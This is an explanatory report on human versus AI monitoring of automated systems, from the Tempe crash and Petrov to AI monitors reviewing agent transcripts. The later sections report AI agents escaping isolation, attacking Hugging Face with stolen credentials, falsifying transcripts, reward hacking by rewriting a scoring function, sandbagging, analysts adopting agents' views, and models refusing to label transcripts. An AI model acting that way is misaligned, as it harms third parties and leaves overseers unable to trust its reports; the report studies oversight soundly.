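Before running automated cars without a driver, companies tested them with a person in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board published the findings of its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

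Investigators quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* said the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It kept changing its classification, and Smart Cities Dive reports that it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was too late for the car to stop.

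The operator could see the road through the windscreen, independently of the software, and could brake or steer at any moment. She had nearly everything an external monitor needs, but she was not paying attention. An interior camera showed her looking down towards where she had put her phone. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. Given the laboratory findings on inattention, Uber should have expected such lapses.

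The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber's weak supervision of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019). The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Volvo's built-in emergency braking was inactive during the test, as KQED reported from the preliminary findings.

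Both the software and the human operator failed at Tempe, so critics of human monitoring can fairly cite the case. But the software failed first, and Uber had left the operator as almost the only safeguard against that. A second person or a working emergency brake might have caught what both missed. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That suggests better detection would have saved Herzberg, though the engineers learned what to fix only from the crash.

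### The Wimbledon line-calling failure

In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges, who had worked at the tournament for almost 150 years, with electronic line calling. The system uses more than 450 cameras across 18 courts, according to RNZ (2025), and calls balls out without a human decision. Until then, players could challenge a line judge's call and have an electronic review settle it, so a person and a machine could both check the same ball.

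On 6 July, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game against Sonay Kartal when Kartal hit a ball past the baseline and no call came. Pavlyuchenkova stopped, and the umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play. He had seen the ball land out but ordered the players to replay the point instead of awarding it to her, according to Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error*. Pavlyuchenkova lost the replayed point and then the game, which she said had been "stolen" from her, according to BBC's *'Human error'*, but she won the match.

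The club first said that an operator had deactivated the system for that one point. It then found that the cameras on part of one side of the court had been off for an entire game, and that the system had failed to make three calls. Helwerth had made the first two himself without knowing that anything was wrong with the system.

That is understandable, because the system is silent both when a ball is in and when someone has switched it off. A monitor's silence is informative only if people know that the monitor is working. A light on the umpire's chair that went out when tracking stopped would have solved the problem without requiring anyone to judge a ball's position better than the cameras. The club instead removed the operators' ability to switch off tracking by hand, according to KSL's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech*. This prevents the same mistake, but it would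 not alert an umpire if the cameras failed for another reason.

Helwerth could see the court for himself, which gave him an independent source of information, but the remedy he chose did not give Pavlyuchenkova the point she had won. The case doesn't show that line judges would be more accurate. They would make more mistakes on close calls, but they would be unlikely to leave a whole line unwatched for a game without anybody noticing.

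### The Petrov incident

Defenders of human monitoring often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at the bunker outside Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. His orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL, but he reported it as a false alarm.

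Petrov later explained that he expected a real attack to involve a barrage of missiles and that he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds in an unusual alignment with the satellites had caused the false alarm. Engineers corrected the error by checking the warnings against another satellite in a different orbit, according to RallyPoint's *Stanislav Petrov*.

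Petrov's knowledge of nuclear strategy mattered as much as his attention. In detection theory terms, he assigned a very low prior probability to an American attack with only five missiles, so he required much stronger evidence than a screen could give him. The radar then provided a check independent of the satellites. Software could make both checks, and the engineers' eventual repair automated something like the second. But nobody had programmed the system to make them in 1983, and Petrov could apply knowledge that its designers had left out.

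The story is weaker evidence than it seems. It depends largely on Petrov's own recollections, and he said in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false. His superiors might also have rejected the warning if he had passed it on. Above all, one correct dismissal shows little about how well a monitor can tell real attacks from false alarms. An officer who automatically dismissed every nuclear warning since 1983 would have been right every time so far, but would also miss a real attack.

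### Attention, information and authority

The people in these incidents all had information that the automated system lacked or had not used. They differed in how closely they were watching and what they could do.

| Person | Watching? | Separate information | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber operator | No | Direct view of the road | Brake or steer at once |
| Wimbledon umpire | Yes | Direct view of the ball | Make calls and stop play, but he did not know the system was off |
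| Petrov | Yes | Knowledge of likely attacks, then radar | Report the warning as false, against his orders |

The Tempe operator had a clear view and full control, but neither helped because the operator wasn't looking. Helwerth was looking, but he lacked one crucial fact about the equipment. If Petrov had seen only the satellite screen, he would have had much less reason to doubt the warning, however attentive he was. If his system had sent its alarms straight to the high command, he could have done nothing about them.

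This counts against both sides of the dispute in their simple form. Critics who blame human inattention are right about Tempe, but inattention was not the main problem at Wimbledon. Those who want a human in the loop have to specify what that person will see and may do. Three incidents are too few to show how much each condition contributes, but the sepsis records also suggest that these conditions matter. The same first-generation Epic model did little for staff at one hospital and seems to have helped patients at another, where a pharmacist also received its alarms.

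### Why incident reports mislead

Suppose the operators of a chemical plant override its software 100 times in a year and are right ten times. One of the ten correct overrides prevents an explosion, so the company investigates and trade magazines write about the operator. The other nine get a line each in a shift log. The plant loses a few hours of production to the 90 needless overrides, and probably nobody records them as mistakes. Anyone who knows only the famous case will think that operators should overrule the software more often, although nine out of ten overrides were wrong.

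Incident reports on software also leave out most of the failures that were prevented. Federal investigators wrote a long report on the death of Elaine Herzberg, but nobody can investigate the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates it has prevented, because that figure comes only from the difference between two rates. Someone who compared incident reports alone would find many crashes by automated cars and hardly any evidence of the crashes they avoided. The reports also don't show how many times Uber's safety drivers took over in time.

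Some failures are never recorded because nobody notices them. Wimbledon discovered that its cameras were off only because a ball landed clearly out and a player stopped. If every remaining shot in that game had been in, the fault might have gone unrecorded. Other cases are kept secret. The public did not learn about Petrov until 1998, according to doc.surf's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident*. Other officers may have dismissed alarms, rightly or wrongly, in incidents that are still classified.

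The causes named in incident reports can also mislead. Wimbledon's organisers blamed human error because a person had switched off the cameras, but they responded by changing the system's design. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause at Tempe, even though the software had been tracking Herzberg for more than five seconds. Counting such verdicts would make people look worse and machines look better than the events justify.

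Incident reports are still useful for showing how a failure can happen. A single incident at Wimbledon showed that a disabled monitor can look exactly like a working one. To find out how often such failures happen, an organisation also has to record ordinary cases, including those where a person intervened needlessly. Even careful studies often omit needless interventions. Boussina and colleagues counted deaths among patients with sepsis, but they did not measure what happened to patients without it who may have received antibiotics because of a false alarm.

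## AI systems that monitor other AI systems

Software can easily record an AI agent's ordinary cases as well as its failures, because it can save every action the agent takes and the reasoning the agent writes down. Nobody has time to read all of these records, so developers and investigators use AI to read them. This AI may have the same weaknesses as the AI it is checking.

### More transcripts than people can read

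In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

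The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at an average of only one million tokens each, one person working full-time would need more than 30 years to read the transcripts.

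So the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly. METR considered the investigation completely infeasible without AI in the time available. For records on this scale, the realistic alternative to an AI monitor is a person who reads a tiny sample.

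### How much misbehaviour AI monitors detect

METR (2025) had begun using language models to look for behaviour that could distort its test results, but it had no ground truth with which to check the models' accuracy. It therefore built MALT, a collection of agent transcripts with human-reviewed labels. Some transcripts contain reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and others contain sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. MALT also includes harmless runs for comparison.

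In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) used these transcripts to test newer monitors. They reran METR's tests with two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also used a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for real users.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest monitors detected nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports about 98% for reward hacking.

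Some of these cases were easy to detect. In one, METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to build a system that solves programming problems. The model changed the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass, and wrote in its reasoning that this would give it a score of 100%. Every monitor flagged the transcript. An agent that didn't state what it was doing would have been harder to catch, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The result for sandbagging may also be optimistic, because most of those cases are artificial. Researchers told a model to sabotage its task and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning.

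Two of the newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A refusal is easier to notice than a missed case, which looks the same as a harmless one.

A monitor in daily use did far worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia and has a built-in AI monitor that checks its conversations. People read every conversation in the test batches as well. In one batch, the monitor caught two of the nine recurring problems that the readers found. In another batch of 100 rounds, it flagged nothing, while the readers confirmed 23 separate defects.

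Much of the gap may exist because Hall and Thompson's monitors looked for specific kinds of misbehaviour defined in advance, whereas almost anything can go wrong with an order. If so, AI monitors will be weakest on problems nobody thought to describe, which is where defenders of human monitoring expect people to be most useful.

However, both studies used human verdicts as the ground truth, so neither could count problems that only the AI noticed. Humans do miss problems. For example, the participants who checked a coding agent's work missed most of its silent defects.

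### Counting cases and catching them

Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sort through. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of the alarms were real. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that ratio corresponds to misbehaviour in about 3% of transcripts.

Serious misbehaviour should be much rarer than that in ordinary use. If it occurred in one transcript in 1,000, a monitor with 98% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate would be right in only about 2% of its alarms, as in the earlier example. A company running this monitor on a million transcripts a day would get about 50,000 false alarms.

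Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they could test are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate doesn't require anyone to work out which alarms are real. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the monitor will flag a share of transcripts equal to

q = p·s + (1 − p)·f

which gives

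p = (q − f)/(s − f)

If the monitor above flags 8% of a company's transcripts, the company can calculate without reading any that about 3.2% contain misbehaviour, since (8 − 5)/(98 − 5) ≈ 0.032.

The calculation depends on knowing the monitor's error rates. If its false-alarm rate on that company's transcripts is 4%, the true figure is 4.3%. Errors in these rates matter much more when misbehaviour is rare. At a base rate of one in 1,000, understating the false-alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point doubles the estimate, and overstating it by the same amount makes the estimate negative.

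Someone has to measure the monitor's error rates, and keep measuring them as the agents change. People can do this by reading a random sample of transcripts, including ones the monitor passed. The sample can be small enough to read when misbehaviour is fairly common, but it would have to be very large to estimate a rate of one in 1,000 accurately. Even a low estimated rate gives little reassurance where a single case could be catastrophic.

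### What the AI analysts got wrong

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to understand particular events, so an average would not have helped them. They described three worries about their AI analysts.

The first was plain error. One analyst left out a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up.

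The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst using the same model moved further from the truth, suggesting that the first account might have been too harsh because other agents had approved the change and the owner might have approved it too.

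The third worry was that GPT-5.6 Sol might deceive the investigators. They were relying on it to report what the agents in the incident had done, and about 5% of those agents were running the same model. The investigators noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have detected one.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. This is a judgement, because the investigators had no human team doing the same work for comparison. But they knew the material well, and the judgement doesn't make their own report look good.

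They found one good way to test the records without relying on the AI analysts' judgement. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The check worked because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately. This mattered because the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as tests.

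### How often language models make the same mistakes

Companies can use a model from another developer as the monitor, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it monitors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models for shared mistakes. On one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, which usually offered ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

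Models from the same company agreed on more wrong answers, and so did models that were more accurate. The accuracy effect remained after the researchers allowed for shared developers and designs. An AI monitor that marks other models' answers therefore gives too much credit to weaker models, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) came to similar conclusions in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that also includes the probability each model assigned to each answer. In 130 models, they found that mistakes became more alike as capability rose, even between models from different developers. They also had nine models grade the free-text answers of 39 others. The graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' actual accuracy.

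Neither of these measures is quite the error correlation in the joint-miss formula, which asks whether two monitors fail on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did calculate it. Nine models from seven developers had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The ground truth was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes with a standard formula from survey statistics:

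effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)·r)

With k = 9 models and r = 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Its majority verdict was right 72% of the time, hardly better than the best single model, whereas nine independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about once in 5,000 if their errors had been independent.

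Choosing models from different developers barely helped. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation.

Kohli estimates that panels of people are roughly twice as independent, equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes depending on the dataset. The comparison favours people because the majority human verdict was also the ground truth, so most people could never be wrong about the same question. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the trend Goel and colleagues report suggests that newer ones could be more alike.

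*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examined pairs of models judging whether fixed claims were true, and counted joint misses, where both models accepted the same false claim. In one set of tests, a simple classifier read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of classifier, joint misses rose slightly.

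By the joint-miss formula, correlation between the models accounted for only about half of the failures that both missed, and the rest came from their individual error rates. If a monitor from an unrelated developer is more independent but less accurate, the buyer gains little. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that the second model's accuracy matters more than its family.

Changing the type of AI may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models built for judging. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors that one of the specialised models made.

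The best evidence in favour of using several AI monitors comes from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which used AI to look for faults in the tests that researchers set for AI agents. Experts had already corrected 24 faults. The best single model found 13 of them, and five models together found 20. This conflicts less with Kohli's result than it seems to, because Kohli's models voted, while here a fault counted as found if any model reported it. As with two monitors, this method produces more false alarms.

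### A second AI or a person

The table applies two of these correlations to the earlier example, in which an AI monitor misses 2% of problems and the second monitor is either a person who misses 20% or another program that also misses 2%. It uses Gorbett and colleagues' correlation between different families and Kohli's average.

| Second monitor | Error correlation with the first | Problems both miss, of 10,000 |
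|---|---|---|
| AI, correlation as in Gorbett and colleagues | 0.26 | 55 |
| AI, correlation as in Kohli | 0.39 | 80 |
| Person, weakly correlated | 0.15 | 124 |
| Person, independent | 0 | 40 |

A second AI detects failures better than a person whose errors are weakly correlated with the first AI's, but worse than a person whose errors are independent of them. So to be the better monitor, the person still needs information or methods that the AI lacks.

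These numbers are rough. The correlations come from short questions that the models often got wrong, and could be higher or lower for monitors that rarely miss anything. The table also assumes that a person reviews every case, which is impossible for transcripts that run to millions of tokens. People could still contribute a lot by reading samples, following up odd results and checking evidence from other sources.

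### Evaluators inside AI companies

A few people already do this work from outside the companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally. In May, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Defenders of external monitoring want outside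 evaluators to raise such doubts, and METR needed private material to do so.

The terms of access vary. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October 2026, and OpenAI announced its embedded assessors in November.

| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, after the Hugging Face incident | About 1,300 transcripts and interviews with nine researchers, to answer seven agreed questions | OpenAI could redact anything that was not public |
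| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access like that of employees | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Each works within an agreed scope | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

According to The Decoder, METR says that to investigate an incident fully, investigators must be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators got nearly complete transcripts and the interviews. They could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so they could establish a great deal about what the agents did but much less about why.

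The investigators also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected, then supplied the much larger set after they pointed out the gaps. It also raised their limit on AI use tenfold. METR took no payment, but the investigators acknowledged that they knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions.

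By this report's definition, such evaluators are only partly external monitors. They have different employers and incentives from the developer's staff, but the developer supplies their data, and they may read it with the developer's own model. Access also doesn't solve a technical problem that Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*: AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

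### Evidence from outside the companies

Some evidence of misbehaviour appears in places the developer does not control. Hugging Face had good reason to watch its own infrastructure, and it locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. Even inside OpenAI, an early sign of trouble was a side effect of the agents' activity. They used an internal system so heavily that it failed on 4 July, and the outage led to a security investigation.

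In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose looking for such evidence systematically. They interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI safety, cybersecurity and human rights investigation about how outsiders could detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They recommend an international monitoring body that is independent of AI developers and relies largely on public sources.

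Their three priorities are conversations that users have shared publicly, signs of unexpected connections between computer systems, and discrepancies between what an AI system reports and what it does. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs an observatory that already collects publicly shared conversations and has documented hundreds of incidents.

There is so much public material that AI would have to do much of the first sorting, with people checking what it picks out. Bollinger and colleagues list meaningful human oversight among the requirements. People would still miss whatever the AI passed over, unless they also read a sample of what it rejected. But an error in a developer's own monitor would not necessarily carry over to this system, because the evidence would come from users and outside networks.

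The proposal is more of a research programme than a working system. When Bollinger and colleagues published it in June 2026, nobody had tested the methods on a confirmed loss of control, because there had been none. They say that nobody can detect one from public sources in real time or with high confidence, and that many of the most revealing records are private. For example, unexpected external connections would be valuable evidence, but Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance of detecting them as low unless regulators obtain access to company data.

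## Who should decide once machines detect better

Even if AI becomes better than people at detecting every kind of failure, that alone won't justify the critics' conclusion that AI should also decide what to do about the failures it finds. But there is a good case for letting AI make some of those decisions.

### Decisions that cannot wait

Asking a person takes time, but automatic emergency brakes act without waiting for the driver. According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), Uber's test car in Tempe, a Volvo, would probably have stopped before hitting Elaine Herzberg if Uber's software had not disabled the car's own emergency brakes.

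Airbus airliners use the same principle. In normal flight, their computers block any pilot command that would stall the aircraft. Elish criticises the way pilots take the blame when automation fails, but accepts that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer.

People often override good advice even when they have plenty of time. Some American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will offend if released before trial. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that judges frequently overrule the software's recommendations to release people. Judges also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

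Salgado-Criado asks whether it might be more ethical, as well as more rational, to have another machine oversee the AI. A human overseer may be ill, badly trained or under pressure from an unscrupulous manager, whereas a program with fixed limits is more predictable. If the program prevents more harm, an organisation that insists on a human overseer accepts extra injuries for the sake of a principle that the injured people may not share.

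This argument is strong where everyone agrees what to do once they know the facts. Nobody disputes that a car should brake for a pedestrian, so the driver or the machine, whichever detects the pedestrian sooner, should control the brakes.

### What detection leaves open

Bail decisions are different because people disagree about what to do even when they accept the same prediction. Suppose a court uses software to assess 10,000 defendants, 1,000 of whom would commit a crime if released. At one threshold, the software flags 600 of those 1,000, along with 900 defendants who would not commit a crime. A lower threshold raises those numbers to 800 and 2,250. If the court jails everyone flagged, lowering the threshold prevents crimes by another 200 people and jails another 1,350 who would have committed none.

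More accurate software would reduce the number of people wrongly jailed for each crime prevented. But as long as it makes mistakes, someone has to choose how many harmless defendants to jail to prevent one crime. A judge who overrules a recommendation to release may be bad at predicting crime, or may worry more about victims than the people who set the software's threshold did.

The choice is easier in the heart-monitoring service, where a missed rhythm and an unnecessary treatment both harm the same patient, so that patient can decide which risk to take. In the bail example, false alarms harm defendants and misses harm victims, so neither group can decide for the other.

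Even a perfect detector would not have the authority to act on everything it found. A doctor may be certain that a patient will die without a blood transfusion, but a patient who is a competent adult can still refuse it. The doctor's knowledge is a good reason for the patient to agree, but it doesn't entitle the doctor to proceed without consent.

The critics reply, with good reason, that people can give a machine authority. Some heart patients, for example, decide in advance to let an implanted defibrillator deliver a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm, without further approval.

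### Setting the values in advance

Organisations could do the same on a larger scale. Salgado-Criado suggests that those who use an AI system set acceptable ranges for measures such as demographic parity, which compares how often the system selects people from different groups. They would revise the ranges with experience. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) similarly want society to agree on how a self-driving car should weigh the safety of passengers against that of pedestrians. But they also want people to have the final say in high-risk decisions, partly because preset rules fail in circumstances their designers did not foresee.

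The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, was such a case. On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water to the steam generators. The automatic system shut down the reactor and started backup pumps, as its designers had planned. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Other valves, which someone had left closed after a test two days earlier, blocked the backup supply. The designers had thought such a combination too unlikely to plan for.

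The operators made things worse. They had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Elish quotes a journalist who said the plant "would have saved itself" if the operators had not intervened.

Leaving unforeseen cases to people is therefore not always better. The operators at Three Mile Island had worse information than the automatic system, and their judgement could not make up for that.

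The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board in 2009, shows how a preset rule can also go wrong. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the computers stopped protecting the aircraft from a stall. One of the pilots raised the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The computer treated extreme readings of the wings' angle to the airflow as invalid, so the stall warning stopped when the stall was at its worst and started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose.

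Everyone agreed on the goal in both accidents, but rules set in advance can also miss a moral question. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a survey in which a Greek teacher asked how to grade a child from Egypt who would be "married off at 12" if held back. Three-quarters of the reservations that teachers volunteered about AI grading concerned moral blind spots of this kind, which better accuracy would not remove.

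Teachers could reasonably disagree about raising that child's grade. A higher grade might protect the child, but it would misrepresent the work and be unfair to classmates. Software given only the exam paper would treat the answer as an ordinary weak one. A rule that sends unusual cases to a person would not catch this one, because nothing on the paper is unusual.

Setting values in advance therefore works well for most decisions, but it fails when the data leave out something that matters. A school can handle such cases without having a teacher approve every grade, but someone who knows the child must be able to raise the problem with someone who has the power to respond.

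### How decisions shift without anyone choosing

We have assumed so far that someone chooses whether a person or a machine decides, but machines can also take over decisions gradually. A bank might begin by having staff decide on every payment its fraud software flags. Customers complain about delays, so the bank lets the software handle small payments alone. A competitor clears payments faster, so the bank raises the limit. New employees then get too little practice to become good at judging cases, which gives the bank a reason to send them even fewer. After a few years the software makes nearly all the decisions, although no manager decided that it should.

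Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that steps like these could eventually make people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system tries to seize power. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to companies that don't. Companies can copy AI cheaply and run it day and night. They also have to meet safety rules and pay taxes when they employ people, but have few such obligations when they use AI. Employers who expect to automate a job have less reason to train people for it, so people become less able to compete.

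Most of Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns why institutions serve people at all. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need their work. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and a government that depends on taxing workers has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI did the work and the government taxed AI profits instead, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The researchers think the result could be permanent and might even lead to human extinction, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

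Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account treats technology as if it developed by its own logic. In this account, feedback always speeds up the loss of human influence, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička borrows a historian's comparison of technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through, and thinks conflict over AI may change its course long before machines run everything.

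The reversal of Britain's exam grades in 2020 supports this objection. Students protested against the grades Ofqual's algorithm gave them, and the authorities withdrew those grades within days. But the algorithm graded a whole year group at once, and each student knew how it had affected them. The bank's customers in the example would have no single event to protest against. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and predict that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion against it. Whether they are right depends on how strong the resistance would be, which nobody can yet measure.

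Other critics accept that AI may take over much of the work but doubt that people would lose control. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, people could ask them where a policy was leading and change course. People could also live on shares in AI companies or on taxes those companies paid. This reply is plausible for rich countries with working governments, but it assumes that citizens could still make their governments collect and share the money.

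In a reply to Kulveit's post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett questioned whether it would be bad for people to lose power to machines. He compared it to the aristocracy's loss of influence in the industrial revolution, which few people regret. But power then passed from some people to others, so the comparison is reassuring only to someone who would be content for it to pass from people to machines.

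### Accountability and the operator who takes the blame

Defenders of human monitoring also argue that people should oversee serious decisions however well machines make them. Their argument runs:

1. Someone must answer for a decision that harms people, and software cannot. *(Accountability.)*
2. People should be able to contest a serious decision before someone who can understand their objection and change the result. *(Contestability.)*
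3. Whoever has power over people needs a right to it that those people can accept. *(Legitimacy.)*
4. So people should oversee AI systems that make serious decisions. *(Conclusion.)*

Liu and Xu defend the premise about accountability. They hold that responsibility for what an AI system does must trace back to people, which is fair only if those people can understand how the system decides and can intervene effectively.

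But someone can be accountable without watching the system. Salgado-Criado gives the example of a lift that injures its passengers. The manufacturer or the maintenance company may have to answer for it, although nobody was operating the lift. The same could be true of an AI system if the law makes clear which company is responsible.

Adding an operator can make accountability worse. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

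After Three Mile Island, newspapers blamed the operators and paid less attention to the control room, which hid the water level, and to the managers, who had known about the clogging for weeks. After the Air France crash, many reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Soon after the Tempe crash, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible.

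Official rules can have the same effect. American aviation regulations make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls. Regulators also consider an autopilot to be working properly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the automation is not at fault under the rules.

Elish's argument is limited because it is based on a few famous accidents and concerns public blame more than legal liability. Elish also describes a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and its manufacturer took the blame. The operators could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public.

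Operators aren't always blamed, and sometimes they deserve to be. But an organisation that cites its human overseer as proof of accountability should be able to show what the overseer could have done to prevent the harm. If the overseer could have done very little, the people who designed the system or chose to use it should be accountable instead.

### The right to contest a decision

Many laws try to protect people by requiring human involvement. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on government algorithms and found that they took three approaches:

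| Approach | Documents |
|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automation | 20 |
| Require or emphasise human discretion | 14 |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 |

The best-known example of the first approach is the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An agency can avoid such a restriction by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

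Discretion isn't much of a safeguard if people use it badly. Green cites London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system and judged them correct three times as often as they were. Requiring "meaningful" involvement doesn't solve this, because none of the documents defines the term. The documents suggest that overseers should understand how the algorithm works, but in several experiments explanations did not help people use an algorithm's predictions and sometimes led them to trust wrong ones.

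In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score that changes no sentences cannot improve them, which leaves no reason to use it.

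Green concludes that people mostly cannot do what human oversight rules require of them, and that these rules make bad algorithms look safe. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that no amount of human review could have made the system appropriate for police use.

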